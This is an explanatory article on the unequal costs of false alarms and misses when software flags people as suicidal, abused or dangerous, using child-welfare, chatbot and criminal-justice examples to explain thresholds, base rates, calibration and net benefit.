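# Asymmetric error costs when AI systems flag people as vulnerable or as risks

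## What it means for a system to flag a person

A system that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error, which have asymmetric costs when one does more harm than the other. Medicine has long faced this problem, since a missed cancer and a needless operation are different kinds of harm. It now also arises wherever software reads messages, case notes or government records and flags some people as suicidal, abused, neglectful or dangerous. Child-welfare agencies use such software to help choose which families to investigate, and chatbot companies use it to notice users who are in distress or who threaten others.

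In the first of two invented cases, Dana, who is nineteen, asks a chatbot to help her write notes to go with the things she is giving to her friends. She is thinking of ending her life but does not mention it. The software that checks conversations for signs of crisis finds none, and the chatbot tidies up the notes. Dana sees no helpline number, nobody asks how she is, and she is in as much danger as before.

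Marcus has a two-year-old who does not sleep. He types to the same chatbot that he will kill her if she draws on the wall again. The software marks him as a threat. An employee who sees only that message passes it to the police, who tell the child-welfare agency. A caseworker looks in the fridge and the bedrooms, questions Marcus and his partner separately, and finds a tired family. The agency closes the case but keeps the file, and a caseworker will read it if anyone reports the family again. Marcus stops telling anyone, including his doctor, how tired he is.

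### Vulnerable, risky, or both

A *flag* is a system's mark that a particular person may be vulnerable or may be a risk to others. Flags for vulnerability cover people who may be suicidal, traumatised, abused, underage, or unable to make a particular decision because they lack mental capacity. Flags for risk cover parents who may be neglectful, users who may be violent, and convicted people who may reoffend. Failing to flag someone who needed it, as happened with Dana, is a *miss*, or false negative. Marcus's flag was a *false alarm*, or false positive, because he should not have been flagged.

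Vulnerability and risk often overlap, although vulnerability seems to call for help and risk for control. Suppose a caseworker writes that a woman's partner hit her while her son slept in the next room. The sentence is evidence that she is a victim, and in a child-welfare file it is also evidence about the boy's home. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) found that caseworkers consistently discussed partner violence as a source of risk to the family.

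This can easily lead to an accusation against the mother. *Gendered Attributions of Blame and Failure to Protect in Child Welfare Responses* defines "failure to protect" as a category of neglect for caregivers who knew or should have known of a risk of abuse and took no reasonable action. It describes the criteria as weakly grounded in science and unevenly applied. Henry, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Substantiated Allegations of Failure to Protect in the Child Welfare System*, read the investigation summaries for 150 randomly selected cases in which one large Midwestern county had upheld such a finding. Agencies most often made the finding against mothers where there was sexual abuse, physical abuse or domestic violence, and against fathers where there was substance use. Many files gave no justification. When workers gave one, it was usually that the adult had learned of the maltreatment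 and had not acted or had not stopped it from happening again. The sample includes only upheld findings, so it cannot show how often abused mothers avoid one.

The consequences of a flag depend partly on the law. According to Hoffer, Yates and Mantler (2025) in *Navigating Services*, several US states define a child's exposure to partner violence as maltreatment, which professionals must report. Alberta requires evidence of emotional harm before an agency intervenes, while Newfoundland and Labrador allows intervention on exposure or risk alone. The caseworker's sentence about the sleeping boy therefore has different consequences in different places. Software can also use that sentence to flag the woman correctly as a victim and wrongly as neglecting her son. In the 13 interview and focus-group studies that Hoffer and colleagues reviewed, mothers described being punished for asking for help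 and distrusting the services that were supposed to provide it.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a system checks 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in danger. The numbers below are invented, but a fairly good system might produce them.

| | In danger (50) | Not in danger (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (135) | 40 correct flags | 95 false alarms |
| Not flagged (865) | 10 misses | 855 correctly left alone |

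The *base rate* is the share of the group who have the condition or pose the risk, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition or risk whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90 percent. *Precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

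The precision figure surprises people who have just heard the sensitivity and specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that these measures start from different information. Sensitivity and specificity start from a person's true status, which nobody knows when the system flags them. Precision starts from the flag, which is all the employee looking at Marcus's message has. That employee needs to know how often such flags are right, and a sensitivity of 80 percent does not measure that.

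Most systems produce a score or a probability, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the level at which a given action follows. With a lower threshold, the imaginary system might find 46 of the 50 people in danger and raise 190 false alarms among the other 950. With a higher one, it might find only 25 and raise 30 false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better system.

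*Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If the system gives 100 of the 1,000 people a probability of 20 percent, about 20 of those 100 should turn out to be in danger. A system can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the women would stay in the same order and any measure of ranking would be unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for cancer surgery. The real model was also somewhat miscalibrated, as there were 23 percent more cancers among 894 women than it had predicted.

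All of this assumes that somebody can eventually sort people into the two columns. A pathologist can do that for a tumour, but it is much harder for suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes suicide risk as a spectrum along which people can move toward crisis and back within a single conversation. A "low-risk" label may be wrong soon after a clinician applies it, and a "high-risk" label can stay with someone whose acute distress has passed and who then suffers harm in the mental health system.

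Child abuse presents a different difficulty because nobody can directly observe a child's risk of future maltreatment. Developers therefore train their models on a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for what they can't observe. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples placement in foster care within two years and a repeat *referral*, which is a report to a child-welfare agency about a child who may be abused or neglected. If the proxy is a repeat referral, the training data label a child whom nobody reports again as not in danger, whatever happens at home.

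### Inferring, deciding and acting

A flagging system infers, decides and acts, and these steps are worth distinguishing even when one piece of software does them all. It infers by turning a message or a record into an estimate about a person, decides by comparing the estimate with a threshold, and acts by doing something to or for the person as a result. At a child-welfare hotline, a model may produce the estimate. A worker then decides whether to *screen in* the referral, which sends it for investigation, or *screen out*, which closes it without one. The action is the investigator's visit if the referral is screened in.

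Chatbot companies make much the same inference but act on it differently. In the company policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggers a banner with crisis resources. Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Some companies also use *escalation*, which means passing a flag to a human reviewer, a relative, a school or the police, though Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that sent self-harm cases to the police.

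How much harm an error does depends mostly on the action taken. For the 95 false alarms in the table, adding a line with a helpline number means 95 people read a sentence they did not need, while sending officers means 95 households find police at the door. The inference and the threshold are the same in both cases. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, makes the same comparison for courts and probation services. Mentoring or job training given to someone who would not have been arrested again may waste money, but it is likely to do less harm than detention, which can disrupt a person's schooling and work and make later arrests more likely.

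The cost of a miss also depends on the act that follows a flag. The ten missed people lose whatever the act would have done for them, which is very little if the act does not help anyone. Some help also needs no flag. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and concluded that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer all of them proven aftercare, instead of picking out the ones an algorithm rates as high risk. Nobody would then miss out on that help because of a low score. Scarce or coercive measures, such as investigating families, cannot be applied to everyone.

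Even a mild act can do harm, including when the flag is correct. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a chatbot that breaks off and shows a telephone number may abandon someone in the middle of a crisis. They add that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. That might be why Dana kept quiet, in which case the fear of one possible act had already undermined the inference.

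If the harm from an error depends on the action a flag leads to, a tool may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) apply this view to the tools that secure hospitals use to predict violence after discharge. They would let such a tool inform the length of a patient's stay only if validation studies show high sensitivity, and discharge planning only if they show high specificity. The sensitivity requirement seems open to dispute, since a false alarm that prolongs a stay deprives the patient of liberty. But the general idea that a tool's use should determine the error rates required of it looks right.

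### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all people whom a system classifies correctly. The system in the table classifies 895 out of 1,000 people correctly, or 89.5 percent. The stricter threshold, which finds only half the people in danger, has an accuracy of 94.5 percent. A system that never flags anyone has the highest accuracy of the three, at 95 percent, even though it misses everyone in danger.

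Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each, which implies a *cost ratio* of one. The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that people judge to be as bad as one miss. Few people who thought about Dana and Marcus would choose a ratio of exactly one, and cancer surgeons don't choose it either. The usual threshold for ADNEX, 10 percent, means accepting up to nine needless major operations for each operation on a woman with cancer. At that threshold the model caught 414 cancers and missed 20, with 164 false alarms, and its accuracy was only 79 percent. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities, it caught a larger share of the cancers, but its accuracy fell.

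Moon and colleagues trained classifiers on questionnaires about parenting attitudes to predict whether children in the child welfare system would go back to their birth parents. Two of the models were 86.4 percent accurate. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 44 cases, in six of which the children did not go back. One model predicted reunification for all 44, so it found none of the six. The other found one of the six but got one of the other 38 wrong, so its accuracy was the same. Six cases are far too few to judge the questionnaires by, but they show that a model can be 86.4 percent accurate while missing most or all of the children who do not go back.

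Researchers who test criminal-justice tools usually report a different single number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues defend it as a fair measure of ranking, but it uses no threshold and therefore does not count misses or false alarms. In the suicide studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 and specificity was above 90 percent, while precision was between 6 and 17 percent.

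Russell looked through validation reports for justice tools and found that they rarely went further than this. One, on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, did not mention false positives or false negatives. Russell's scan was informal, but systematic reviews support it. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies covering almost 600,000 people. Most reported only the AUC. Two reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending, and in the larger study the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of secure-hospital patients, of which nine reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values and one reported calibration.

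Practice may be improving. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a 2026 validation of a violence tool called FoVOx2, does report predictive values and warns that they depend on the base rate and the threshold. Tools for predicting violent extremism are further behind. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a December 2025 review, found too little evidence to guide a choice among them, and a 2016 review had reached a similar conclusion.

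Better reporting would not settle how much each error should count. Russell notes that common machine-learning packages weight the two errors equally unless the programmer changes the setting, and that keeping the default is also a value judgement. Justice agencies leaned toward intervention even before they had software. A single miss can upset a whole community, while a false alarm does a small harm to one person, whom the public seldom hears about, so officials sometimes have reason to intervene too often.

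## What each error costs, and how the costs set the threshold

Child protection offers evidence on the size of these costs, because economists have measured what happens to children after an agency takes them from their parents. Researchers compare children whose investigators recommend removal more readily with children whose investigators recommend it less readily. Agencies often assign a family to the next investigator on the rota, so similar children can have different chances of entering foster care by luck alone. Directly comparing removed children with those who stay at home would mislead, since agencies tend to remove the children who are already worst off.

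Joseph Doyle used this method in Illinois. His *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007) found that school-aged children on the borderline of removal tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings, although the estimates were imprecise. His *Causal Effects of Foster Care* (2013) also pointed towards harm from removal. Max Gross and Jason Baron's *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022) applied the method to Michigan but found that removed children suffered less maltreatment afterwards and did better at school. Ronja Helénsdotter's *Surviving Childhood* (2024) compared strict and lenient judges in Sweden and found that removal raised a child's risk of dying young.

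These findings conflict less than they seem to. The method measures the effect of removal only on borderline children, whom a strict official would remove and a lenient one would leave. It doesn't measure the effect on children in such danger that every official would remove them. The borderline also differs from place to place. An agency that removes many children will take some from families with milder problems, and those children have less to gain. Foster care varies too. In Michigan most of the children went home, and the gains appeared after they did, which suggests that their parents had changed in the meantime. A long stay with a series of foster families might do much less good. Swedish courts also remove teenagers for their own behaviour, so the Swedish cases differ in kind from many American ones. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

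In borderline cases in Illinois, leaving maltreated children at home seems to have been the better choice on average, even though it looks like an obvious miss.

### Investigations that find nothing

Most referrals never lead to foster care. In the county that Grimon and Mills (2026) studied in *Better Together*, workers screened out about 70 percent of them, and investigators removed a child only in extreme situations. The harm to most families investigated by mistake is therefore the investigation itself. An investigator visits the home, speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who made the report, and has 60 days to complete forms on the child's risk and safety. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that agencies in the United States investigate about 37 percent of children before adulthood.

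A false alarm can harm a family even without a visit. According to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025), the state creates a case file when someone reports a parent, even if the report does not meet its criteria, and officials can use the file against the parent if another report comes in. One false alarm can thus make the next one more likely. Grimon and Mills note that families often don't know about a referral that the agency has screened out, so the parents may not know that the file exists.

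Investigations can also do good. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which some workers saw a risk score, and children's injuries fell although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. This is indirect evidence that investigating the right families prevents harm, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from investigating the wrong ones.

### Reports that nobody investigated

In November 2023, first responders in Louisville, Kentucky, found an eight-year-old girl in bed who weighed 22 pounds (10 kilograms). She nearly died of neglect. Ladd (2026) reported in *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* that a year earlier, someone had told the state's child protection service that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly. The service screened out the report.

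The importance of that report is clear now, but staff who read it in 2022 had to compare it with thousands of others. The Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *Kentucky's Children* (2026) lists 91,234 referrals for 2024. The state screened in 44,353 of them, and the other 46,881 did not lead to an investigation. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026) found that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) puts the number at 79 in 2024 and 63 in 2025, among cases reviewed by a state panel.

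Dividing the 2024 figures gives one death or near-death for about every 600 reports the state screened out. This rate is rough because some of the earlier reports came in before 2024, and some children had probably been the subject of several. It also leaves out abuse that was not fatal or nearly fatal.

The legislature asked its own research staff to look at the process. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, was limited to describing how staff sort reports and counting where the reports go. According to Focal News, the review counted 58,778 reports that the state investigated in 2025 and more than 61,000 that it did not. Of those not investigated, 33,827 did not meet the criteria and 27,695 were marked as needing resources, so staff saw a problem in some of the reports that the state did not investigate.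 The counts don't measure how many of the children were in danger. The review also lists common criticisms of the process, which are that the criteria are narrower than the law, that repeated reports go unlinked, and that screening for neglect fails to distinguish it from poverty. The first two faults would cause misses and the third would cause false alarms, so Kentucky may investigate some groups of families too rarely and others too often.

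Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that agencies had already received, but not investigated, a report about most children later confirmed as victims for the first time. This suggests that many misses happen after someone has reported a concern. But because the calculation includes only confirmed victims, it does not show what share of all uninvestigated reports concerned a child in danger. The harm to some of these children may also have begun only after the first report.

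### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a person has a probability *p* of being in danger. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An agency that acts is wrong only if the person is not in danger, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. An agency that does nothing is wrong only if the person is in danger, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

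*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Charles Elkan set out a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The rule needs only the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to express either of them in money. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If 21 people each have exactly that probability of being in danger, acting on all of them produces, on average, 20 false alarms and avoids one miss. At a ratio of 20, those false alarms are together as bad as the miss would have been.

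An agency with a low threshold can act on an accusation without believing it. If the threshold is 5 percent, the agency will act even when it thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the person is not in danger.

### What counts as the cost of a miss

A missed person loses only the benefit that the action would have brought, so C_FN is usually smaller than the whole harm they suffer. Focal News describes a five-month-old girl in eastern Kentucky who died in May 2022 while sharing a bed with her great-aunt, an uncle and a sibling. Months before, the state had screened out a report about the mental stability of the great-aunt's husband. A caseworker did visit the home a month before the death, but judged the baby's sleeping arrangement "appropriate". If the state had responded to the earlier report with a similar visit, she might still have died, though a more careful visit might have saved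 her.

The correction can be large. If a harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm but the action prevents only a quarter of it, C_FN is 5 instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 4.8 percent to about 17 percent. If the action prevents none of the harm, C_FN is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so there is never a reason to act. Any harm that the action does to people who really are in danger must also be subtracted from C_FN. If that harm outweighs the benefit, as it may have for the borderline children in Illinois, acting is wrong at every probability.

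*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) uses the term "intervention strength" for the effect of intervening. In its example, a school assigns tutors to pupils at risk of failing, and the intervention strength is the probability that a pupil who would fail without a tutor succeeds with one. If it is zero, the tutoring prevents no failures, however well the school picks the pupils.

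In setting the threshold, *p* has to mean the probability of harm if nobody acts. Records contain what happened, whether or not somebody acted. If past visits kept certain children safe, the records show those children as safe, and a model trained on those records will underestimate the danger to similar children whom nobody visits. Using the model to cancel visits would then expose such children to that danger.

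The law does not always allow agencies to weigh benefits in this way. Mishler and colleagues point out that hotline workers must screen in any case where a child is in apparent danger, however unlikely an investigation is to help. Workers still have some room for judgement within that duty. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, but workers who used it did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. One explanation Grimon and Mills consider is that the workers also asked which families would benefit from another visit. A family with a long record may have a high score but gain little from another investigation, while a visit may be more useful to a family whose circumstances have recently changed.

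### A threshold for each response

Because the costs of an error depend on the action taken, each action has its own threshold. Suppose the software had estimated a 3 percent probability that Dana was suicidal, instead of missing her altogether. The costs below are invented, and one unit is the harm of asking someone an unnecessary question.

| Response | Cost if she is not in danger | Harm prevented if she is | Threshold |
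|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gently asks how she is | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Someone calls a relative | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Police visit her | 300 | 700 | 30% |

At a 3 percent chance that she is in danger, only the question is worthwhile. Its expected benefit is 3 and its expected cost is just under 1. Calling a relative has an expected benefit of 5.4 and an expected cost of 19.4. The police visit is the worst option, with an expected benefit of 21 and an expected cost of 291, even though the table assumes that it prevents the most harm when she is in danger.

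Whether a 3 percent risk is high enough to act on depends on the action. It is high enough to ask Dana how she is, but much too low to send police to her door. A system that uses a single crisis threshold for both actions will either ask too seldom or call the police too often.

A response can pass its own threshold and still be worse than another response. If the probability were 12 percent, calling a relative would be better than doing nothing, but asking the question would be better still, with a net benefit of about 11 compared with 4 for the call. On these numbers, the extra harm the call prevents outweighs its extra cost only when the probability is above about 19 percent.

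Dana's answer to the question would also be new evidence, an advantage that the table leaves out. If she says she has been thinking about dying, the probability might rise to 25 percent, and calling a relative would become the best of the three options. If she explains that she is moving abroad and giving away her furniture, the probability falls and nobody needs to call anyone. A mild first step can therefore be worth taking even when it does little good by itself, but it has to be mild for her. If she hides her thoughts because she fears what would follow, an awkward question may lead her to hide them better. If the relative is the reason for her distress, the numbers in the second row are wrong for her.

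### The ratio behind an existing threshold

The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of *p* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*, whether or not anyone intended it. The 10 percent threshold for ovarian surgery implied a ratio of nine. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 1.5 percent for diabetes, because research suggests that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above that level. This implies a ratio of about 66, which seems plausible, since patients lose little more than some time to an unneeded test, while those who learn early that they have diabetes can manage it better.

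The same calculation shows that equalising error rates can mean weighing errors differently for each group, which few people who ask for equal rates intend. In the survey data that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues analysed, a single risk threshold of 1.5 percent would miss 1.7 percent of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. Screening White patients above 0.9 percent and Asian patients above 2.5 percent would equalise the two rates at 0.7 percent. But those thresholds imply that a missed case is 110 times as serious as a needless test for White patients, and 39 times as serious for Asian patients. Relative to a needless test, the policy would therefore treat a missed case as almost three times as serious when the patient was White.

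Wrong probabilities distort the ratio in a similar way, so a threshold derived from costs works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a model that ignores race and puts a hypothetical Asian patient's risk at 1.15 percent, below the threshold, when the actual rate among such patients is close to 2 percent. The same model puts a White patient's risk at 1.9 percent when the actual rate is 1.3 percent. The clinic is therefore applying several ratios while believing it applies the same one to everybody.

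Kentucky had one death or near-death for every 600 screened-out reports. Investigating all of those reports solely to prevent those cases implies that preventing one is worth putting families through roughly 600 investigations, even if every investigation worked. If one in ten worked, the ratio would be about 6,000 to one. Many people might accept 600 investigations to save a child's life, but fewer would accept 6,000. The investigations would also uncover less severe abuse, which makes them easier to justify than if they only prevented deaths and near-deaths.

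Some systems flag a fixed share of cases, such as the riskiest quarter of calls to a hotline, instead of setting a probability threshold. The probability at the cut-off then depends on who else was reported. If schools start reporting more minor worries, that probability falls and the implied ratio rises, even though nobody has decided that false alarms matter less.

### Comparing whole systems

A threshold tells an agency what to do about one person. To choose between systems, or between settings of one system, it needs a total. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), which they called *net benefit*. It starts with the people a system correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, after dividing the false alarms by the cost ratio. In a group of *N* people, with *t* for the threshold,

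net benefit = (correct flags / *N*) − (false alarms / *N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last factor is one divided by the cost ratio. If the ratio is 20, it takes 20 false alarms to cancel out the benefit of one correct flag.

The imaginary system that checked 1,000 people, 50 of them in danger, had three settings. The table gives the net benefit of each setting, and of the two policies that need no system, as a number of people per 1,000.

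| Policy | Correct flags | False alarms | Net benefit, ratio 1 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High threshold | 25 | 30 | −5 | 19 | 23.5 |
| Middle threshold | 40 | 95 | −55 | 21 | 35.25 |
| Low threshold | 46 | 190 | −144 | 8 | 36.5 |
| Flag everyone | 50 | 950 | −900 | −140 | 2.5 |

If missing someone is as bad as flagging someone wrongly, the best policy is to flag nobody, which also had the highest accuracy. The middle threshold is best if a miss is 5 times as bad, and the low threshold if it is 20 times as bad. A decision curve plots these totals over a range of thresholds, so readers can find their own ratio and check whether the system beats both flagging everyone and flagging no one. If it doesn't beat both, the system is useless to them, even if it ranks people well.

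Net benefit can only be as good as the ratio and the outcome used to calculate it. If the outcome is a proxy, a flag counts as correct when it correctly predicts the proxy. Net benefit also counts every correct flag as preventing the same amount of harm, which is doubtful if only because the investigators differ in skill.

Mishler and colleagues studied what happens when error costs enter a system too late. They used more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to train a model to predict whether someone would report the child again within six months if the agency screened out the call. The model flagged the riskiest quarter of calls. A second step could then change the flags to bring the error rates for Black and White families within one percentage point of each other while keeping the total cost of errors as low as possible. That total was the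 false-alarm rate times one weight plus the miss rate times another.

When false alarms counted more than 1.5 times as much as misses, the second step removed nearly all the flags. When misses counted more than twice as much as false alarms, it flagged every call. Between those weights, it left the flags almost unchanged.

Mishler and colleagues had expected this. The second step received only the family's race and the model's yes or no, not the underlying score, so it could not tell calls just below the cut-off from the safest ones. Once it was worth flagging the average unflagged call, it was worth flagging them all. The fairness requirement did not prevent this, since a system that flags everyone has the same error rates for every group. Mishler and colleagues would have preferred to train the model with the fairness requirement from the start. A simpler precaution is to keep the score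 until somebody makes the decision, because applying the cost ratio requires information that a plain yes or no leaves out.

The right ratio also depends on the outcome being predicted. A ratio of 20 may be reasonable for serious abuse, but a second call to a hotline is a much smaller matter. About a quarter of the children in the Allegheny data were reported again. If a programmer used the same ratio to predict those repeat reports, the threshold of 4.8 percent would flag nearly all the calls for investigation, even if the second step had access to the scores.

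### Too few investigators

The formula assumes that an agency can act on everyone above the threshold, which child-welfare agencies generally cannot do. Focal News reports that Kentucky law limits each worker to 25 cases but that the average in June 2026 was 30. In a county where a child died in 2023, three investigators were doing the work of eight, and the child's caseworker had 60 to 65 cases. The panel that reviews such deaths wrote in 2016 that screening out reports "may also serve to control workload".

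When visits are scarce, a needless visit also takes the place of a visit to another child. The agency has to raise the threshold until the number of flags matches the number of visits it can make. In the table, a ratio of 20 favours the low threshold, which produces 236 flags. If the agency can make only 55 visits, it has to use the high threshold, which finds 25 people instead of 46 and reduces net benefit from 36.5 to 23.5. The agency still considers a miss just as bad, so its higher threshold does not imply a lower ratio. The lost net benefit is a reasonable measure of the value of more investigators.

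Scarcity also changes the order in which people should get help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that pays for rides to court so that people don't miss their hearings and face arrest. Rides cost five dollars a mile, and the budget is 10,000 dollars for 10,000 people. To get as many extra people to court as possible, the city must consider how much a ride improves each person's chance of attending and how far away they live. Somebody who will almost certainly miss court may be a poor choice if their ride would use up the money for three others. Spending the budget this way brings 730 more people to court, but only about 30 percent of the rides go to Black residents, who live further from the courthouse in the simulation. Giving them half of the rides brings 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either answer is the correct one, so a city has to decide whether the more even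 division is worth 20 fewer court appearances.

### Is it better to be safe than sorry?

People often defend a low threshold by saying that it is better to be safe than sorry. This argument is well founded in cases like the Louisville girl's, because a death is permanent, while most families recover from an unnecessary visit. That difference supports a high cost ratio, which can justify acting on quite small probabilities. In Dana's case, it justifies asking a question at a probability of 3 percent.

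But the saying assumes that acting is safe. The Swedish study suggests that removal can end in a death, so either choice can cause irreversible harm. The saying also treats each case as if it were the only one. If Kentucky had investigated every report it received in 2024, its already overloaded workers would have had about twice as many investigations. They would have had less time for children known to be in danger, and would have failed to protect some of them.

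False alarms can also cause misses by discouraging people from talking about their problems. After his visit from the caseworker, Marcus stopped telling his doctor how tired he was. If he does become dangerous to his daughter, fewer people will be able to notice. The cost of a false alarm should include these later misses, which are hard to measure because they result from what people no longer say.

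In the imaginary group of 1,000, flagging everyone is better than using the low threshold only if a miss is more than 190 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible when a flag adds a helpline number to the end of a reply, but much less plausible when it starts an investigation. If a flag sends police to someone's home, the ratio would mean that mistaken visits to 190 households do less harm in total than one successful visit prevents.

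### Harms that do not fit on one scale

A more fundamental objection is that the whole calculation is a mistake. A child's broken arm and a parent's humiliation are different in kind, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to be 20 times the other. They also happen to different people. A parent might reasonably object to being harmed for the sake of a child in some other family, whatever the totals are. The studies of removal do not help, since they measure arrests, earnings, maltreatment and deaths, and somebody still has to decide how much each matters.

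The usual reply, that agencies cannot avoid the comparison, is true. They act in some cases and not in others, so their thresholds imply a ratio between the harms even if they refuse to name one. But that ratio only describes what an agency does. It may come from a staff shortage or a software default, so it does not show that the harms are comparable.

Choosing a threshold rarely requires an exact ratio. In the table, the middle threshold is best for any ratio between about 4 and 16, and the low threshold is best for any ratio between about 16 and 190. Someone who thinks a miss is somewhere between 30 and 100 times worse can therefore choose the low threshold without settling on a number. Even people who disagree may find a setting they can both accept. If the agency uses the middle threshold instead of the low one, net benefit falls only slightly for a person with a ratio of 20, from 36.5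 to 35.25, but rises from 8 to 21 for a person with a ratio of 5. The middle threshold is then a sensible compromise that doesn't require either person to change their view of how bad the harms are.

Some harms should perhaps stay out of the calculation. A legislature can forbid an action below a certain standard of evidence, however large the expected benefit, because it regards freedom from that action as a right. It can also require an action, as with the duty to screen in a child in apparent danger. Such rules protect people even if the estimated costs change. They still need a threshold, because someone has to decide how much evidence makes a danger apparent.

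## Why a score cannot be read without a base rate

A threshold derived from costs is useful only if somebody knows the probability that a flagged person is in danger. That probability depends on both the system's error rates and how common the danger is among the people it checks.

Suppose a company runs a classifier on a million users to find those who are suicidal. Its sensitivity is 90 percent and its specificity is 99 percent, which would be very good for this task. If 0.15 percent of the users are suicidal, there are 1,500 of them, and the classifier flags 1,350. It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12 percent of its flags are correct.

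| Base rate | Suicidal users | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because almost nobody in any row is suicidal, while the number of correct flags rises tenfold. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, finding every suicidal user would raise precision only from 12 to 13 percent. Raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 percent would bring precision to 57 percent.

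### How common is suicidal planning among chatbot users?

The middle row matches a published estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that checks single messages therefore works at a lower base rate than one that checks users, and would have lower precision at the same error rates. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly. It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

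The 0.15 percent is the share of users who show signs, which may differ from the share in danger. Dana never mentioned suicide, so she would not be counted, and some people who write explicitly about suicide are not about to attempt it. Counting such users also requires a detector, which makes errors. If a company counted the flags in the middle row, it would conclude that 1.1 percent of its users were suicidal, about seven times the true share. Even if no users were suicidal, the company would still count 1 percent of them as suicidal.

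Anthropic gives no prevalence figure in its account of how Claude handles these conversations. Its classifier is designed to detect fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real suicidal thoughts. That seems reasonable for showing a banner with helpline numbers, but the share of conversations it flags would overstate the share of users at risk.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Those in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem made up 0.21 percent of the total, while those that touched on mental health at all made up 4.90 percent. The 23-fold difference comes entirely from the definition, and neither figure is an estimate of suicidal planning.

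McBain and colleagues also checked their classifier against human judgements of 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87 percent, a specificity of 95 percent and a precision of 67 percent. These figures imply that about a tenth of the sample concerned mental health. They cannot all hold for the full collection, because a classifier with a specificity of 95 percent would flag 5 percent of conversations even if none concerned mental health, and this one flagged slightly fewer than that.

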